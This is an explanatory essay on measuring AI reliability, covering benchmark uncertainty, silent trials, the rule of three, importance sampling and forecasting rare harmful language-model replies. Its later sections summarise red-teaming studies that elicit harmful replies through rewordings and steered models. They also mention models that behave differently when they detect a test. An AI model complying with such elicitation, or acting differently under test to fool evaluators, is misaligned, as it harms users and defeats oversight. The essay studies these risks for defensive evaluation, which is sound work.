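Most people who read AI test results have a benchmark score, not a random sample of deployment cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) separates two things such a score can mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

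Generalized accuracy is less certain than benchmark accuracy, because running a model repeatedly on the same questions shows how consistent its answers are, but not how it would do on different questions. Suppose a model averages 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions, with ten runs of each, and its chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error is then 0.4 points for its benchmark accuracy and 2.5 points for its generalized accuracy. A hundred more runs of each question would reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy to about 0.1 points, but that of generalized accuracy would stay at about 2.5.

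Keller and colleagues fitted *generalized linear mixed models* to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. A mixed model treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider range of difficulties, and estimates that range along with each language model's ability. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions, than for accuracy on the benchmark. Two language models could differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence was too weak to say which would do better on similar questions.

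The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but required more assumptions about the questions. They also showed where the uncertainty came from. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, their results varied less between runs of the same question than on the logic task, but more between questions. More questions would therefore be more useful for the table task, while repeated runs would help more with the logic task.

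Neither quantity is the deployment error rate. "Questions similar to those in the benchmark" means questions that the same people might have written or selected in the same way. For the half-and-half test, those are more cases in the same equal mix, so its generalized error rate is still 11%. Widening the interval doesn't move its centre towards the 3.8% that users would see.

### Silent trials

An estimate from an archive can still be wrong about live use, because the data may arrive in a different format or the patients may have changed. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. The sampling frame is the actual stream of cases, and the system's mistakes can't harm anyone.

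*The Silent Trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In development, the model had an AUC of 0.90, and it could have gone into use on the basis of that result. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right obstructed kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent-trial datasets.

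Smaller discrepancies are harder to detect. If an archive sample and a silent trial each have 1,000 labelled cases and an error rate near 3.8%, the two estimates must differ by about 1.7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A clinic needs about 1,400 labelled cases to measure the silent-trial error rate to within one percentage point.

Hiding the output also avoids a problem in the study of Epic's updated sepsis model, where an alert could prompt treatment that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Doctors still decide who gets a confirming test, so the trial needs follow-up, or a random audit where ethical, to count cases that both the doctors and the system missed.

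A silent trial can't show what people will do with the output. Reinke and colleagues give the example of software meant to help doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. It had improved detection in earlier validation, but in a randomised trial in community practice it didn't improve detection of adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. It also increased the number of irrelevant findings and made the procedure longer. A silent trial could have measured how many polyps the software marked correctly, but only a trial in which doctors used it could show that patients were no better off.

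## Rare and severe failures: what representative samples cannot show

A random sample contains each kind of failure about as often as users will encounter it, so very rare failures may not appear at all, however carefully the tester draws the sample. A sample of 1,000 cases is enough to measure an error rate of 4%, but failures that could kill someone may be hundreds of thousands of times rarer.

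### The rule of three

Suppose a tester checks $n$ independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of $n$ cases finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A test of 300 cases with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 cases without a failure. If the tester finds one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and ruling out the same rate takes about 950,000 cases.

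Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it ($1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$). Over a billion conversations, the failure would happen about 100 times. Finding no failures in a sample of one million wouldn't show that the number will be that low, because the upper bound on the failure rate would still be three per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

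The rule of three also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to notice. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for them. They assumed that an audit would reliably spot a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given 1 in 230,000.

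### Miles without a death

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher death rate than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

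That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars' safety before release.

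Since then, companies have collected much of the evidence by putting the cars on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance.

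An independent study supports the general finding for a wider range of crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Researchers could reach these conclusions with far fewer than 11 billion miles because serious crashes are more common than deaths and the improvement was much larger than 20%. Evidence on deaths alone is still limited. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely support the claim that Waymo's death rate is no higher. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion at that pace.

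Adding up miles also assumes that the cars and roads stay similar enough for earlier miles to remain relevant. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update and every change in operating conditions could invalidate earlier experience. The human baseline is also uncertain because it varies with many factors. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a chatbot's clean record may become outdated even sooner.

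*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Engineers have reasons to trust a design before it reaches the road, and a clean record adds to that trust. Suppose a system fails either once in 10 million cases or once in 100,000, and then handles 300,000 cases without failing. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the lower rate was correct should now be 99.4% confident, while someone who started at 10% should be only 68% confident. A strong conclusion still depends on good evidence from other sources.

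### Sampling where failures are likely

If testers know where failures concentrate, they can sample more cases there and then weight the results to match actual use, as in stratified sampling. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations, and a filter marks 1% of them as risky. The chatbot fails in 1 in 10,000 of the risky conversations and 1 in 10 million of the others. That makes 1,000 failures in the risky group and 99 in the rest.

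A random sample of 100,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure. If the tester instead samples 90,000 risky conversations and 10,000 others, they can expect to find about nine failures. Each sampled risky conversation represents 111 in the full population, so nine failures give an estimate of 1,000, which is close to the true total of 1,099.

The estimate is less reliable for the other group, where each sampled conversation represents 99,000. The sample will almost certainly contain none of that group's 99 failures, so the estimate will leave them out. If it does include one, the estimate will jump from 1,000 to 100,000. Even a sample with no failures doesn't rule out a large number in the group. By the rule of three, 10,000 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 297,000 failures. The design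 measures the risky group well, but a claim about the total requires some other reason to believe that the filter catches most failures.

*Importance sampling* generalises this method. The tester draws cases from a distribution $Q$ that favours failures, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution $P$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z_i)\,\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)},$$

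where $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. As with inverse-probability weighting, every case that could fail needs some chance of selection.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a program learn $Q$ from a model's mistakes. They took school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The failures clustered tightly. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling such inputs more often gave the same precision as uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs, though the gain was much smaller in other cases. Two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem differed 2.4-fold in their failure rates.

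They mixed some draws from $P$ into $Q$ to keep the weights from getting too large. If a tenth of the draws come from $P$, no weight can exceed 10. The weights in the chatbot example already have roughly this limit, but one unexpected failure could still multiply the estimate a hundredfold.

The program also needs some failures to learn from. When a round of sampling finds none, the program leaves $Q$ unchanged. Kim and colleagues therefore excluded combinations of model and problem that had too few failures to study. Their method is good for measuring a failure that testers can already produce, but much less useful for discovering one that nobody has seen.

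### Rare replies to the same prompt

A language model can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely reply to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

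To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it wrote. They sampled replies from this version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the 50 add up to 0.05 failures, and the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

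But the unsafe version may not fail in the same ways as the original. If it is only half as likely as the original to write some harmful reply, that reply has a weight of 2, and finding it once would add 0.4 percentage points to an estimate of 0.01%. The sample will usually miss it, so the estimate will usually be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the sample contains many failures.

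Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly increase the chance of a harmful reply. They reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't reliably indicate the risk when many people ask the same thing in their own words. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on commercial models, and it relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

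Two other methods from 2026 try to avoid some of these requirements. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version of it. As the model writes, they shift their sampling budget towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the failure. They still need to read the model's internal activity to choose those replies.

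*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a rare failure occurs using only a model's replies. The method works in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an endless one, the chance of an endless reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method creates new prompts by slightly changing the ones whose replies passed the last threshold. With as few as 200 replies, the researchers could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote far too much.

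This works for length because replies can be a little too long before they are much too long. It would have trouble with a failure that has no milder form. The prompts also come from a mathematical distribution over words, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in deployment.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A tester can also take the prompts that came closest to causing a failure and use them to forecast what would happen with a larger number of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed this approach at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They start by estimating each prompt's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. This lets them measure a prompt's risk even if the model has never failed on it.

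The researchers convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Between these points, $-\ln p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is:

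| Riskiest prompt in every | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

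Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their methods when the first ones fail. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope. If a different kind of prompt causes the worst failures and none of the 1,000 test prompts is of that kind, the ten highest scores will not reveal the danger.

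Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method could extend further, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear over that range.

### What a stress test can establish

All these methods estimate how often a failure will happen, but a developer doesn't always need to know that before acting. If a tester gets a chatbot to give working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer has good reason to fix it whether the prompt comes up once a month or once a century. One example proves that the failure is possible, and a stress test is the quickest way to find one.

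How often a failure occurred in past traffic can also be a poor guide to future risk when people want the system to fail. A prompt that appears once in 10 million ordinary conversations may appear thousands of times a day after someone posts it online. For this kind of risk, it is more useful to ask how hard the failure is to find than how often users have found it by accident.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search designed to provoke failures can find ones too rare ever to come up in practice. Fixing all of them takes time away from other problems, and a crude fix may make the chatbot refuse legitimate questions. The case for fixing a failure regardless of its frequency is therefore strongest when the harm is grave and the fix takes little time and causes few such refusals.

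A stress test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The testers may have tried the wrong kind of attack or stopped too early. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the prompts aren't a random sample of what users will do, so ten thousand unsuccessful attacks don't show that the failure rate in use is below 3 in 10,000.

When a search for failures finds nothing, the result is stronger evidence of safety if the search was likely to find any failures that exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the search would find such a flaw 95% of the time, but only to about 18% if it would find the flaw 10% of the time.

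Developers can measure this by planting flaws in test models and counting how many testers find without being told where to look. Even if testers find all 20 planted flaws, the exact form of the rule of three means they could still miss up to 14% of flaws like these. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. A developer who cites a clean stress test as evidence of safety should therefore report both the number of attacks and the search's success rate on known flaws.

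### Weighing severity

An overall error rate counts every failure equally, so common mild errors can hide rare grave ones. Multiplying the number of failures by the harm each one does gives the *expected harm*, which allows a comparison. The figures here are hypothetical and cover a billion conversations:

| | Common mild error | Rare grave failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
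| Number of failures | 10 million | 100 |
| Harm from each (mild error = 1) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm | 10 million | 100 million |

Suppose a model makes mild errors in 1% of cases, and a grave failure is 100,000 times rarer but does ten times as much harm in total. Halving the mild errors would cut the overall error rate from 1% to 0.5% and prevent 5 million units of harm. Eliminating the grave failure would prevent 100 million units but leave the error rate at 1%. A developer who judged improvements by the error rate alone would choose to halve the mild errors, even though that prevents far less harm.

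This calculation needs the rate of the grave failure, which a representative sample measures worst. A sample of one million conversations with no grave failures gives an observed rate of zero, and so an expected harm of zero, whatever the severity. The upper bound of three per million gives an expected harm of 3 billion units. A range from zero to 300 times the harm of the mild errors is too wide to help much, so the decision has to rest on other evidence, such as stress tests, or on limits to what the system can do if it fails.

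The severity figure is also a judgement. If a grave failure causes a death and a mild error wastes a few minutes, someone has to decide how many wasted minutes are as bad as a death, and some people would reject the comparison. The total also leaves out who is harmed, whether they agreed to the risk and whether anyone can repair the damage.

Expected harm is the same for 100 separate failures as for a 1% chance of 10,000 failures at once. The difference matters for AI systems because many copies of the same model can share a flaw and fail on the same day. A hospital might cope with errors scattered over a year but be overwhelmed by the same number in an afternoon.
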